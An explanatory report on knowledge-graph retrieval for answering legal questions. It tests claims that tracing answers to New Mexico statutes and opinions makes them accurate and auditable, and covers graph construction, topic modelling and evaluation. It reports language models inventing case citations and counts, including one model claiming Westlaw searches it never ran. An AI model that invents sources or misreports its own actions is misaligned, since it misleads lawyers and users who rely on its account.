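# Knowledge-Graph Retrieval in Law: Whether Tracing a Language Model's Answer to Its Sources Makes Its Reasoning Auditable

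## Legal questions, language models and the two claims to be tested

Knowledge-graph retrieval is a way of answering questions with a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A program first searches a structured database, and the model then writes an answer from the results. In law, the database holds statutes and court opinions and records how they are connected, such as which chapter a section belongs to or which sections an opinion cites. Researchers build such systems partly because a language model without this search can write fluently about a case that no court ever decided.

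In *Bridging Legal Knowledge and AI*, Barron, Eren and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind for New Mexico law. They claim that it gives more accurate answers than language models on their own, and that a user can trace its reasoning to the law behind it. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how law is organised and how language models produce text.

### Statutes

Legislatures pass laws, called statutes, one at a time, and compilers then sort the text by subject into a code. New Mexico's code is the New Mexico Statutes Annotated, or NMSA 1978. All the state's courts and departments must treat it as the official compilation (Justia, *Recognition as official compilation*, 2019).

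A citation to the code shows where a provision is located. Justia's *Healthy Workplaces* (2025) lists section 50-17-3 as the third section of article 17, on healthy workplaces, in chapter 50, on employment law. The section is divided into subsections with capital letters, paragraphs with numbers and subparagraphs with small letters. In FindLaw's copy, 50-17-3(C)(1)(a) lets employees take sick leave for their own illness or injury. The smallest units make little sense alone. "Preventive medical care" is a complete subparagraph, and readers need the lines above it to know who may do what for that purpose. Provisions also depend on text elsewhere. For some salaried staff, section 50-17-3 relies on a category in the federal Fair Labor Standards Act.

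The text at an address can change. The New Mexico Legislative Council Service's *Legislative Drafting Manual* (2015) has separate instructions for enacting, amending, repealing and recompiling a section (moving it to a new place in the code). Section 12-1-7, which makes NMSA 1978 official, has itself changed. The version in Justia's *Recognition as official compilation* (2018) covers "printed and electronic copies" of the compilation, while the wording a year later refers to free electronic publication. Anyone who asks what section 12-1-7 provides therefore has to supply a date. A law can also pass in one year and take effect in another. The Healthy Workplaces Act, which contains the sick-leave section, dates from 2021 but took effect on July 1, 2022, according to the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions' *About New Mexico Paid Sick Leave (Healthy Workplaces Act)*.

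### Court opinions and precedent

A court opinion is a written explanation of why judges decided a case as they did. It is often long and mixes several kinds of material, only some of which is law. *Smith v. South* (Compton, 1955), a child-support case before the New Mexico Supreme Court, recounts the parents' quarrel, reprints the trial judge's findings, quotes courts elsewhere and sends one unresolved question back for a decision. In the same document, a second judge dissents in part and lists the legal questions that he thinks the majority left open.

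The binding part of a court's opinion is the holding, the ruling on a legal point that the court needed to decide the case. Other remarks are dicta, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow. A 1996 water dispute contains both. A landowner, Williams, sold his land to the Caviness family, and after his death his estate sold the water rights to a company, KRM. Writing for the state's Court of Appeals, Bosson (1996), in *KRM, Inc. v. Caviness*, held that the water rights had not passed automatically with the land, because nobody had ever used the water to irrigate it. Bosson also remarked that earlier cases would support attaching water to land where the owner used it for livestock. That remark was dicta because the court did not need it to decide the case.

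Judicial opinions matter to people outside the case because of precedent, the principle that courts follow earlier rulings on the same point. New Mexico has had three levels of court since 1965: trial courts, the Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court. Mattis's *Precedential Value of Decisions of the Court of Appeals* distinguishes vertical precedent, under which lower courts follow higher ones, from horizontal precedent, under which a panel of appeal judges must follow an earlier panel of the same court.

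The Supreme Court enforced vertical precedent in 1973, after the Court of Appeals abolished "unavoidable accident" as a defence in negligence suits. The Supreme Court had twice declined to abolish it. Stephenson (1973), writing for the Supreme Court in *Alexander v. Delgado ex rel. Delgado*, held that the Court of Appeals had no authority to overrule a higher court. The justices then agreed that the defence should go and abolished it themselves. A line of older cases lost its authority on that point, although the text of those opinions stayed the same.

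A later court can also withdraw a single sentence of an opinion. In *Walker v. United States*, the New Mexico Supreme Court considered a rancher's claim that water rights carried grazing rights with them (Bosson, 2007). Bosson, by then a justice of that court, corrected the livestock remark from the 1996 opinion and directed that it no longer be cited for the idea that water attaches to land, except in the case of irrigation. The same decision relied on other parts of the 1996 opinion as good law. The livestock sentence still appears in *KRM*, with a notice at the top of the online copy that a 2007 decision affects the case. Lawyers look for such notices in a citator, a service that records whether later cases or laws have overruled, limited or replaced an authority.

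### Answering from memory

Unaided recall means that a language model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The program running the model selects one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, called weights. Training automatically adjusts these weights so that the model better predicts the next token in an enormous body of text written by people. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions.

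A language model's weights do not contain a collection of court opinions that it can look up. A model can often reproduce a famous constitutional clause almost word for word, because the clause occurs thousands of times in the training text. It is much less able to reproduce a state appeal ruling that occurs there twice. The format of a legal citation, however, occurs constantly. New Mexico's current style is a year, a court and a serial number, as in 1996-NMCA-103. A model that has learned this pattern can fill in a plausible year and number and put two plausible surnames in front. It generates the citation token by token, without comparing the result with a list of real cases.

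*Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (Barron, 2025), a dissertation that continues the New Mexico work, gives an example. When asked which citations were common in malpractice appeals, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 offered a *Smith v. Jones* from 2018 and a *Doe v. Roe* from 2020, each with a volume and page number. Barron reports that neither appears in recognised legal collections. Lawyers have included citations like these in court filings.

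Figures can arise in the same way. Barron and colleagues asked several models how many New Mexico Supreme Court cases mention habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. Nvidia's Nemotron, running offline and unable to look anything up, answered that there were over 1,300, with 450 before 1950, 550 from then to 2000 and 300 since. The three parts add up correctly, but the model had not counted any cases. When Barron asked the question again for the dissertation, Nemotron answered 127 to 170 and described searches in Westlaw and Google Scholar. Such output is usually called hallucination, which means a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement.

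Recall does not always produce this result. Several models in the same tests declined to give a number, and some named real and relevant statutes on malpractice. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, whereas many current assistants can search the web before they answer. The same model may rely on unaided recall for one question but not for the next.

### Chunks, vectors and graphs

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches a collection of documents before the model writes its answer. The developer first divides the collection into chunks, the pieces of text that the system indexes and retrieves as units. A chunk may be a section of a statute or part of an opinion. Barron and colleagues tested chunks of 3,000 characters that overlapped by 500, which keeps a short passage at a boundary whole in at least one chunk. When a user asks a question, the system looks for the most relevant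 chunks and adds their text to the model's input beside the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model then generates its answer token by token, as it would without retrieval. The retrieved text can affect its predictions, but retrieval does not change the model's weights or what it learned in training.

Many systems choose the chunks by vector search. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training leads it to give similar lists to passages of similar meaning. It turns the question into a vector too. A common measure of how close a question *q* lies to a chunk *c* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

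cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system ranks the chunks by this score and returns the top few. It can therefore find a provision on "earned sick leave" for a question about "paid time off when I am ill", although the two phrases share no words.

A knowledge graph stores something different. It is a database in which labelled relations, called edges, join items, called nodes. ("Graph" here means a network, not a chart.) Each edge, with the nodes at its two ends, records one fact:

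- section 50-17-3 *contains* subsection B
- *KRM v. Caviness* *cites* section 72-5-22
- *Walker v. United States* *corrects* *KRM v. Caviness*

A program searches a graph by following edges that meet a stated condition. Suppose a lawyer wants every Court of Appeals opinion that cites section 72-5-22, a provision on water and land. The program starts at the node for that section, follows each "cites" edge back to the opinion it came from, and keeps the opinions from the Court of Appeals. It can return these opinions as a list or count them. If an answer, or part of one, links to a node that holds legal text, that node is its source node.

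Graph retrieval is a form of RAG because a language model still writes the answer from what the search finds. A developer can combine it with vector search, as Barron and colleagues do.

### Precise legal queries

A precise legal query is a question with a checkable answer: a count or list, the content of a provision, or what a named case held. Whether a tenant should sue is not a precise query, because it is a matter of judgement on which two good lawyers may disagree.

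The habeas corpus question requires a count, and the New Mexico system answered 215. Its collection held 5,727 Supreme Court cases from Justia, a free legal publisher. Anyone with the same files could repeat the count after settling details such as whether a mention in a dissent qualifies and when the collection closed. Unlike most legal questions, a question that requires a count cannot be answered from a single document.

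How sick leave accrues under the Healthy Workplaces Act is a question about the content of a provision. In FindLaw's text, listed as current in January 2024, employees earn at least one hour of leave for every thirty hours they work, or the employer may grant the year's 64 hours in advance on January 1. Someone who works a full-time year of 2,080 hours accrues a little over 69 hours at the minimum rate, but the employer need not let them use more than 64 hours in twelve months. Even with a question like this, a careless reader could confuse the two rules, which are in the same subsection, and give 64 hours as the limit on accrual.

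A question about a named case might be what the court held in *KRM v. Caviness*. A correct answer has to include the ruling that the water rights did not pass automatically with the land, but it must not add that KRM owned the water, because Bosson did not decide that. The contract of sale might still have shown that Williams and the Caviness family meant the rights to go with the land, and the Court of Appeals sent that question back to the trial court.

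### Accuracy and auditability

The accuracy claim is that a system with graph retrieval answers precise legal queries correctly more often than a language model relying on recall alone. Barron reports that citation accuracy in legal question answering rose from 57% to 100%. A researcher can test this type of claim without knowing how the system works inside, but needs a set of questions, an answer key and a rule for scoring refusals and half-right answers.

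The auditability claim is about how the system reached its answer. Barron and colleagues write that their system "provides traceable reasoning by referencing the KG" (knowledge graph). An answer is traceable if there is a recorded link from it to the sources and search steps used, which another person can follow. Auditability is more demanding, because it requires that a competent outsider can establish from records, with reasonable effort, how the system reached the answer and whether the answer is right. An answer key cannot test this, so someone has to give the records to a lawyer who did not help build the system and see what the lawyer can establish from them.

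Either property can exist without the other. Suppose a model working from recall answers that New Mexico employees earn an hour of sick leave for every thirty hours of work. The answer is correct, and the model might do as well on a thousand similar questions, but it leaves no record of where any answer came from. A lawyer could not tell from a high score which answers were wrong, and would still have to look up the statute before vouching for any one of them.

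Suppose a system with a knowledge graph answers that in New Mexico a right to water livestock passes with the land, and links the answer to paragraph seven of *KRM v. Caviness*. The paragraph is genuine, and its last sentence supports the answer. Anyone could trace the answer to its source in a minute, but the answer would still be wrong because the Supreme Court withdrew that sentence in 2007.

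## How a graph of statutes and court opinions is built and searched

A program can move from *KRM v. Caviness* to the 2007 decision that corrected it only if somebody has put an edge between the two cases. The people who build a graph decide which texts to include, what counts as a node and which relations to record. *TUSI* (2026), a set of test questions on Persian law, describes the usual order of work. Developers index the texts as a graph, a program uses the graph to guide its search, and a language model writes from the results. The indexing therefore limits both the search and the answer.

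### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

Papers often call legal graphs hierarchical. The word can mean a tree of topics, a set of layers or an enacted order, and only the last has legal authority.

Legislatures and their official compilers set the enacted order, which runs from a code down through chapters and sections to a lettered subparagraph or a single sentence. A provision's place in that order can affect its meaning. In *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025), Hudson de Martim of Brazil's Federal Senate cites a clause of the Brazilian constitution under which nobody has to do or refrain from doing anything unless the law requires it. Read alone, the clause could pass for a general remark about legality, but its place in a title on fundamental rights helps to show that it protects individuals against obligations without a legal basis.

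A program builds a topic tree statistically, by grouping documents that use similar words and then splitting the larger groups into smaller ones. This can bring together provisions that are far apart in the code. Barron and colleagues adopted the method because chapters and sections do not always match the patterns in the wording. But no legislature approved the groups, and different program settings would produce different ones.

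Designers may divide the graph into layers, with the facts of past cases in one, rules in another, and the general concepts that connect them in a third. A search for a rule then does not return only cases whose facts resemble the user's. Lawyers also distinguish facts from rules, but the layer that holds a text does not affect its legal force. A machine-written summary does not become binding by being stored in the same layer as an article of a criminal code.

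All three look alike in a database because each is stored as nodes beneath other nodes. For example, a language model wrote the label "Irrigation and Water Rights Regulations" for a group of 2,630 sections with similar vocabulary, but a user who sees a New Mexico section listed under it could easily mistake it for a chapter title.

### The New Mexico collection and its topics

Barron and colleagues built that group from law published on Justia. Their crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, collected 265 constitutional provisions, 28,251 statutory sections, 5,727 Supreme Court cases and 10,072 Court of Appeals cases. They then processed the four collections separately.

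For each collection they made a matrix *X*, a table of numbers with a row for every word and a column for every document. Each number is the weight of one word in one document. The weighting scheme, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in the document and less weight the more documents contain it. "Irrigation" might therefore have a high weight in a section on ditches, while "shall" would have a low weight almost everywhere.

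The researchers also dropped very rare and very common words. In the statutes, a word had to appear in at least 30 sections and in no more than 70% of them, which left 7,508 words. For the opinions, they set the minimum at 50 cases, which left 8,425 words for the Supreme Court and 10,189 for the Court of Appeals. Because the constitution is so short, they accepted words that appeared in as few as five provisions, but only 416 remained. A technical term that occurs in only 20 statutory sections therefore has no influence on the statutory topics, however important it may be in court.

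The next step is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates *X* as the product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

*X* ≈ *W* · *H*

*W* gives the strength of each word in each topic, and *H* gives the strength of each topic in each document. Take four imaginary sections. A and B regulate water, C regulates employment, and D sets the pay of workers who maintain ditches. Their matrix *X* might look like this:

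| Word | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| irrigation | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| ditch | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| employer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| wages | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Two topics are enough to reproduce it. *W* is:

| Word | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| irrigation | 3 | 0 |
| ditch | 2 | 0 |
| employer | 0 | 2 |
| wages | 0 | 3 |

and *H* is:

| Topic | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
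| Topic 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the strength of "wages" in each topic by that topic's strength in section D, then adding the results, gives the word's weight in D: 0 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 6. The other fifteen numbers are calculated the same way. The program isn't given a list of legal subjects. It starts with rough values for *W* and *H* and adjusts them until their product is as close to *X* as it can get. Topics emerge because some words tend to occur together.

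With real law, the match is never exact. The statutory matrix has about 212 million cells, most of them zero, while *W* and *H* together have about 429,000 for the twelve broadest statutory topics. That is too few to reproduce every detail, so documents with similar wording end up sharing a topic.

Section D contains both topics, water with a strength of 1 and employment law with a strength of 2. A program that assigns each document only to its strongest topic would put D with employment law, and a reader who opened the water group would not find it. The New Mexico trees have this limitation. Their twelve broadest statutory groups add up to exactly 28,251 sections, so each section has one place. Similarly, the group of Supreme Court cases labelled "Denial of Petition for Habeas Corpus" holds 82 cases, although the system counted 215 that mention habeas corpus.

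Factorisation also requires choosing the number of topics, *k*. In the example, a single topic would have to combine water words and pay words, and the product would be far from *X*. Three topics could fit no better than two, and the program would have to split a topic arbitrarily. Barron and colleagues automate the choice with NMFk. For each candidate *k*, it makes copies of *X* with slight random changes, factorises every copy and compares the topics. A topic that reflects a real pattern in the wording should appear in nearly every copy, whereas an arbitrary split will vary.

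NMFk measures this stability with a silhouette score. Let *a* be a topic's average distance from its counterparts in the other copies, and *b* its average distance from the nearest group of different topics. The score is:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score is close to 1 when the counterparts are nearly identical and everything else is far away. The method looks for a *k* that gives high scores and a small difference between *X* and *W* · *H*, neither of which measures legal importance. It uses a binary search to avoid testing every value.

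The program builds a tree by repeating the procedure inside every group of at least 100 documents, down to a fixed depth. The constitution had too few provisions to divide further and stayed at ten groups. The statutes went from twelve broad groups to 985 at the ends of the branches. The Court of Appeals cases ended in 420 groups and the Supreme Court cases in 248.

A language model then wrote a label for each group. Some labels name a single subject, such as "Taxation and Revenue Collection Oversight". Others cover groups with no single subject, such as "Arraignments, Tribal Jurisdiction, Divorce, Bond Conditions, Motor Licensing", the label for one set of appeal cases. Because the researchers factorised each collection separately, water law has three broad groups with different names, one each for the constitution, the statutes and the Supreme Court. None of these groups links a water statute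 to the cases that interpret it.

Alongside the topics, Barron and colleagues built a vector store, the database for vector search. They divided the constitution into paragraphs, the statutes into sections or clauses, and the opinions into chunks, then used an embedding model from OpenAI to convert each piece into a vector. Each piece keeps identifying details, such as the chapter and section titles of a statute or the name and citation of a case. Without these details, the system could retrieve a relevant passage but not show the reader where it came from.

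### What the New Mexico edges join

The documents, topics and words all became nodes in one graph. Barron and colleagues report these totals, counting each edge at the node where it starts:

| Node type | Nodes | Outgoing edges | Legal citations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 2,469 | 92,634 | – |
| Topic keywords | 11,076 | 8,281,843 | – |
| Other vocabulary | 132,423 | – | – |
| Constitutional provisions | 265 | 9,067 | 41 |
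| Statutory sections | 28,251 | 1,930,707 | 81,353 |
| Supreme Court cases | 5,727 | 2,437,161 | 76,478 |
| Court of Appeals cases | 10,072 | 4,176,288 | 131,230 |
| **Total** | **190,283** | **16,927,700** | **289,102** |

Three quarters of the nodes are words. Even if all 289,102 citations became edges, they would make up only 1.7% of the graph's nearly 17 million edges. An average opinion has about 419 outgoing edges and 13 citations. Most edges therefore record that a document contains a word or belongs to a topic, or that a word is prominent in a topic. Only a small part of the graph could show how legal authorities depend on one another.

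GPT-3.5 extracted the citations. The same model had invented *Smith v. Jones* when answering from memory, but this task was easier because the text was part of its input. The researchers gave it each case or section with an instruction to "find all references to the Constitution, Case Law, or Statutes in the text", and it returned a numbered list. Some of the references are to sources outside the collection, namely the United States Constitution, the state's administrative code or its court rules, and the table has no node type for them.

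The instruction also covered only the references themselves, not how the court treated them. In the resulting list, an opinion that relied on *KRM v. Caviness* would look the same as *Walker v. United States*, which withdrew a sentence from *KRM*. The later discussion of errors in the graph covers whether the lists are complete and correct.

The word edges are still useful because they can find documents that the topics miss. The researchers looked up "estoppel", the principle that can stop people from going back on a position they have taken. The word is a leading keyword in 14 topics, but 328 topics contain it in their vocabulary. Their diagram of the word's connections includes 853 cases and statutes, 621 of which are linked to it both as a topic keyword and as ordinary vocabulary.

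A search can also combine word edges and citation edges. One test question was which citations are common in Court of Appeals cases that mention malpractice. A program can start at the node for "malpractice", go to the Court of Appeals cases that contain the word, and count how many of them cite each source. The system's answer put section 41-5-1 first, with 36 cases, and section 41-5-13 second, with 35, and anyone with the same graph could repeat the count.

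The vocabulary consists of single words, so it does not include phrases such as "habeas corpus". A program can find opinions that have edges to both words, but it has to check the text to see whether the words appear next to each other.

### Graphs that copy the structure of legislation

In *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026) built a graph of German federal law without topics or word nodes. They wrote a parser, a program that recognises fixed patterns in text such as a section sign followed by a number, and ran it on the official consolidated text of 58 codes. The resulting graph has 168,469 nodes and 240,507 edges of two types. "Contains" edges lead from a code through its titles, sections and subsections to sentences, numbered items and lettered items. "Cites" edges lead from a sentence to the provision it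 mentions.

The graph has 22,253 "cites" edges. Each ends at a particular sentence, numbered item or lettered item, so a reader can open the official text and check whether the reference is there. None of these edges links one code to another, so the graph is in effect 58 separate trees under an empty root, and a search that needs two codes has to find a starting point in each. The graph leaves out court decisions, because Siddig and colleagues kept them for testing it, and it does not record older wording of the codes.

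*Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) proposed a design for Brazilian legislation, later called SAT-Graph, that is meant mainly to handle older wording. It separates a provision from its text. Article 6 of the constitution is one lasting node, and each wording it has had is a dated version node. Where a law exists in several languages, the text is attached to a language node beneath each version.

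Suppose someone asks whether the Brazilian constitution listed housing among the social rights in 1995. The program finds the most recent version of Article 6 as of that year, the 1988 original, which lists education, health, work and several other rights but not housing. For 2001, it would find the version in force since February 15, 2000, which does list housing. A separate node, called an action, records that Amendment 26 ended the old version and produced the new one. Without this node, a reader could see that the two texts differ but would have to look elsewhere for the reason.

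Storing a complete constitution after every amendment would create many duplicates, so the design reuses the parts that stayed the same. For example, a 1993 amendment changed chapter 4 of title II. The graph needs new versions of that chapter and everything that contains it, but the new title II can point to the 1988 versions of its unchanged chapters.

The model also supplies the missing context for fragments like "preventive medical care". Before indexing a small unit, the program puts the parent's text in front of it. A parent's text also includes its children's text, as in the German graph.

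In the later paper, de Martim gives each version two periods, one when it is formally valid and one when it applies in practice. Having both is useful for laws like New Mexico's sick-leave law, which took effect the year after it passed.

Brazil's National Congress already has an official system for classifying federal laws by theme, and de Martim would use this and the enacted order instead of computed topics. De Martim argues that legislators and subject specialists have already grouped the law, and that an algorithm's groups take more resources to produce and are less reliable. This argument has some force for statutes, but opinions have no comparable official arrangement below the level of the case, so statistical topics are more useful there. Both papers propose designs and report no experiments, and the first leaves case law for future work.

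### Graphs organised around facts, rules and factors

*LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts criminal charges under Chinese law from a description of the facts. Its graph has three layers. The fact layer links each past case to the articles of law it cites and to the offence of which the court convicted the defendant.

The second layer, called the ontology, describes cases in general terms. It leaves out details such as dates and places and keeps four kinds of feature: the defendant's characteristics, the criminal conduct, the victim's characteristics and the state of mind. A program links each case to those with the most similar features, and an algorithm groups closely linked cases into communities, each with a summary. Like the New Mexico topics, these communities depend on a measure of similarity, and no court has endorsed them.

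The rule layer joins articles of law to judicial interpretations, which are official guidance on applying them. It also gives each article a checklist generated from its text. For fraud under Article 266, the checklist asks whether the defendant invented facts or hid the truth, whether the victim was misled as a result, and whether the victim parted with property because of the mistake. The checklist is only a restatement of the article, so if it left out the question about property, the program could approve a fraud charge when the victim had parted with nothing.

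*Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Ho, Colby and Fisher, describes a graph organised around a single American doctrine, fair use, which permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. The statute requires courts to consider four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The graph covers 283 opinions in 209 cases from 51 courts. Each opinion has separate nodes for the facts, the passages on each factor and the conclusion. A search can therefore find cases with a similar purpose, such as parody, even if one case concerns a film and another a song.

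In this graph, the categories come from legislation, but a language model assigned paragraphs to each factor. It was instructed to copy paragraphs word for word, and Ho and colleagues compared its selections with the original opinions. They identified legal citations with EyeCite, a program written for that purpose. The graph also records which courts hear appeals from which others, a hierarchy that determines whose rulings bind whom.

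*Domain-Partitioned Hybrid RAG for Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes an Indian graph that relies more on a language model. The model extracts eleven types of item from the texts, including judges, offences and punishments. As in New Mexico, a model's reading determines what enters the graph, but the edges state legal relations, such as which judge decided a case or which other cases it cites.

### One question from start to answer

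Barron and colleagues asked their system how sick leave accrues under New Mexico's Healthy Workplaces Act. The system first needs a starting node. If the user mentions section 50-17-3, the system can look up that address. Otherwise it usually relies on vector search, and the best-matching chunk includes the address of its section.

Other designs find the starting point differently. In de Martim's proposal, the user can first limit the search to one law, chapter or date, and the program then compares the question only with texts inside those limits. Chen and colleagues combine three searches because a description of a crime may contain no legal terms. Their program looks for cases with similar features, similar cases within the best-matching community, and cases linked to the offences that seem likely. It then pools the results.

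From the starting node, the program follows edges to other nodes. If the graph has the necessary edges, one might lead from section 50-17-3 up to the article that contains it, where other sections may define its terms. Another might lead to a provision the section relies on, and incoming edges might lead to opinions that cite it. The developer has to limit this search because the number of nodes reached grows quickly. At 13 citations per opinion, two steps along citations could reach about 170 further authorities, and one step through a common word could reach thousands. Siddig and colleagues stop after one step and compare three rules for what to add: the unit that contains the passage, the provisions the passage cites, or both.

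The program then collects the text stored at the nodes it has reached. More text can supply a missing condition, but it also takes up space in the model's input. In the German graph, adding the whole section around a subsection raises the average passage from about 71 words to 415. When a search finds too many texts, the program has to rank them. For fair-use opinions, Ho and colleagues use the formula:

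*s* = *w*<sub>text</sub> × text similarity + *w*<sub>cit</sub> × citation score + *w*<sub>court</sub> × court score

Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the three weights add up to 1. For example, a trial court's opinion might have scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and an appeal court's opinion 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If only similarity, the first score, counts, the trial court's opinion ranks first, by 0.9 to 0.6. With equal weights, the appeal court's opinion ranks first, by 0.8 to 0.4. Users set the weights, so two lawyers who ask the same question can get different cases.

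The citation score comes from PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from widely cited opinions. The score favours older cases, because a recent one such as *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a major Supreme Court decision of 2023, has had little time to collect citations. After ranking the cases, the program can also fetch opinions that the top-ranked ones cite.

Some systems check this material before writing an answer. In *LegalGraphRAG*, a component called the Auditor compares the facts with the checklist for each article. It removes any article it judges not to apply, along with the cases and charges that depend on that article.

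Finally, the program gives the question and the selected text to a language model, which writes the answer. The New Mexico system's answer included both of the statute's rules, that leave accrues by hours worked and that the employer may grant the year's leave in advance. If the program finds no relevant part of the graph, it uses only the best passages from vector search, so an answer may not use the graph at all.

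The steps also differ in how reliably another person can repeat them. De Martim points out that interpreting the question, finding a starting point by similarity and writing the answer all involve uncertainty, whereas following edges from a known node does not. On an unchanged graph, following the same edges from section 50-17-3 will always lead to the same provisions. If that is the wrong section to start from, the program will reach the wrong provisions every time.

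## Answering from retrieved law compared with answering from memory

Following the graph's edges exactly is useful only if it leads to correct answers. The evidence for the accuracy claim is stronger for some kinds of questions than for others, and the New Mexico tests mix several kinds.

### The New Mexico question sets

Barron and colleagues tested their system on two sets of questions. The first set has 25 questions, with five each on the state constitution, the statutes, the Court of Appeals opinions and the Supreme Court opinions, and five that ask for quantities. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and a lawyer checked them. The researchers gave the questions to their own system and four others: GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website, Google's Gemini through its website, and Nemotron.

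The researchers scored attempts and accuracy separately. A model that said it could not answer got 0 for the attempt, and any other response got 1. For accuracy, an answer got 3 if it was correct or nearly so, 2 if it was mostly correct with minor misunderstandings, 1 if it contained some truth and a significant error, and 0 if it was wrong or invented. Separate scores distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that invents a case. But the scale can reward guessing. The researchers acknowledge that models sometimes earned points for a number close to the right one, even when the "database lookups" behind it were flawed.

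The paper presents the results as a bar chart of attempts and correct attempts. Barron and colleagues do not explain how they converted marks from 0 to 3 into correct or incorrect, who gave the marks, or whether the markers knew which system had written each answer. The set is also small, with only 25 questions. A system that answered 20 correctly would score 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 91%.

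The choice of questions matters more than their number. The researchers wanted to show the limits of general models, and they aimed for "highly specific queries" that a non-expert could check by searching for a term. The test therefore favours any system that can search. The competing models dated from 2023 and 2024, and none had the New Mexico collection. The system had both the documents and a graph of them, so a higher score cannot show whether the graph helped or access to the documents was enough. To find out, the researchers would have had to give a competing model the same documents through ordinary text search, a comparison that later work such as *LegalGraphRAG* makes.

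Some questions also contain part of their own answer. One published question is what happens to a bill if the governor neither signs it nor returns it within three days, Sundays excepted. The system correctly answered that the bill becomes law unless the legislature has adjourned, preventing its return. The United States Constitution has almost the same rule for the president, but with a ten-day limit, and the question already states the three-day limit. A model with no documents could therefore answer well by recalling the federal clause. Barron and colleagues print only their own system's answer to this question, so the example doesn't show that another system would have failed.

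The second set has 60 questions, all written by a legal expert. This time the rivals were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Nemotron and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and computer programs scored the answers by comparing them with reference texts. One of the four measures, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has *L* words, the usual score is:

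*P* = *L* / words in the answer

*R* = *L* / words in the reference

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference is "The water rights did not pass automatically with the land". An answer that leaves out "not" shares nine words with it and scores 0.95, although it reverses the ruling. The answer "Buying the land did not by itself give Caviness the water rights" is right but scores 0.36 because it is worded differently.

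The other three measures use trained models to judge whether one text follows from another or conflicts with it. These could detect a missing "not", but Barron and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini Pro scored well on coherence and factual alignment while often giving vague or invented answers. They warn that such scores do not capture invented citations or gaps in reasoning. The 60-question test is therefore weak evidence about legal accuracy, whichever system scores higher.

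### Counts and lists

The system and the other models differ most clearly on the habeas corpus question. In the later version of the paper, dated May 9, 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro gave no number and recommended searching Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main American legal databases. GPT-3.5 answered that there were about 72 cases. Nemotron gave 127 to 170, down from over 1,300 in the earlier version. The New Mexico system gave 215.

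The later version attributes the example to the 25-question study, but two of the models quoted in the example, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, are listed as comparison models only for the 60-question study. It is therefore unclear which experiment produced these answers.

Declining is the right response for a model without the files. Yet the three models that declined would get 0 for the attempt, while Nemotron would get 1 and possibly some marks for accuracy, because 170 is only about a fifth below 215.

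It is harder to say whether 215 is correct. Barron and colleagues call the figure "specific and reproducible", but a program with a mistake will also give the same number every time. They do not describe checking the count by hand or publish the query that produced it. The query matters because the graph has no node for the two-word phrase.

A program could have counted the cases linked to "habeas", which would include an opinion that discusses a "habeas petition" but never uses the phrase "habeas corpus". It could have counted the cases linked to both words, which would include an opinion that mentions "habeas relief" and cites the encyclopedia *Corpus Juris Secundum*. Or it could have searched the stored text for the exact phrase, which requires no word nodes. The three totals are probably close, since lawyers rarely write "habeas" in an opinion without "corpus" nearby. Someone with the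 files could settle the matter by running all three searches and reading the cases that don't appear in all three results.

Questions like this favour a database because the right answer is, in effect, the number of files in its own collection that contain particular words. Training does not give a model a list of New Mexico opinions with those that mention habeas corpus marked. Even a model that had memorised every opinion would have to go through all of them to count, and it would also need a record of which ones Justia had published when the crawler visited.

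Lawyers do ask such questions, so the advantage is real, but it comes from searching a complete collection. Ordinary text search can also do this, as can a current AI assistant that has the files and permission to run a program on them.

Lists are a less one-sided test, because a model may remember which authorities are important without being able to count them. When Barron and colleagues asked for common citations in malpractice appeals, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro both named New Mexico's Medical Malpractice Act, whose first section, 41-5-1, also came first in the system's count. GPT-4o also named five cases, but none of them is among the ten authorities that the system found most often. The case that the system found most often was *Cervantes v. Forbis* from 1964, which 18 of the appeals cited. If the citations in the graph are complete, GPT-4o recalled the right statute but not the cases that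 judges cite most.

### What a named case held

How well a model answers questions about a particular case from memory depends on what it has learned about that case. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Large Legal Fictions*, before the New Mexico work began. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on 5,000 randomly chosen cases from each of three levels of the American federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where trials take place. They asked fourteen kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what it held, in more than 800,000 queries.

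For nine kinds of question, the researchers checked the models' answers against existing databases. They counted answers that did not match as hallucinations and refusals to answer as non-hallucinations. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

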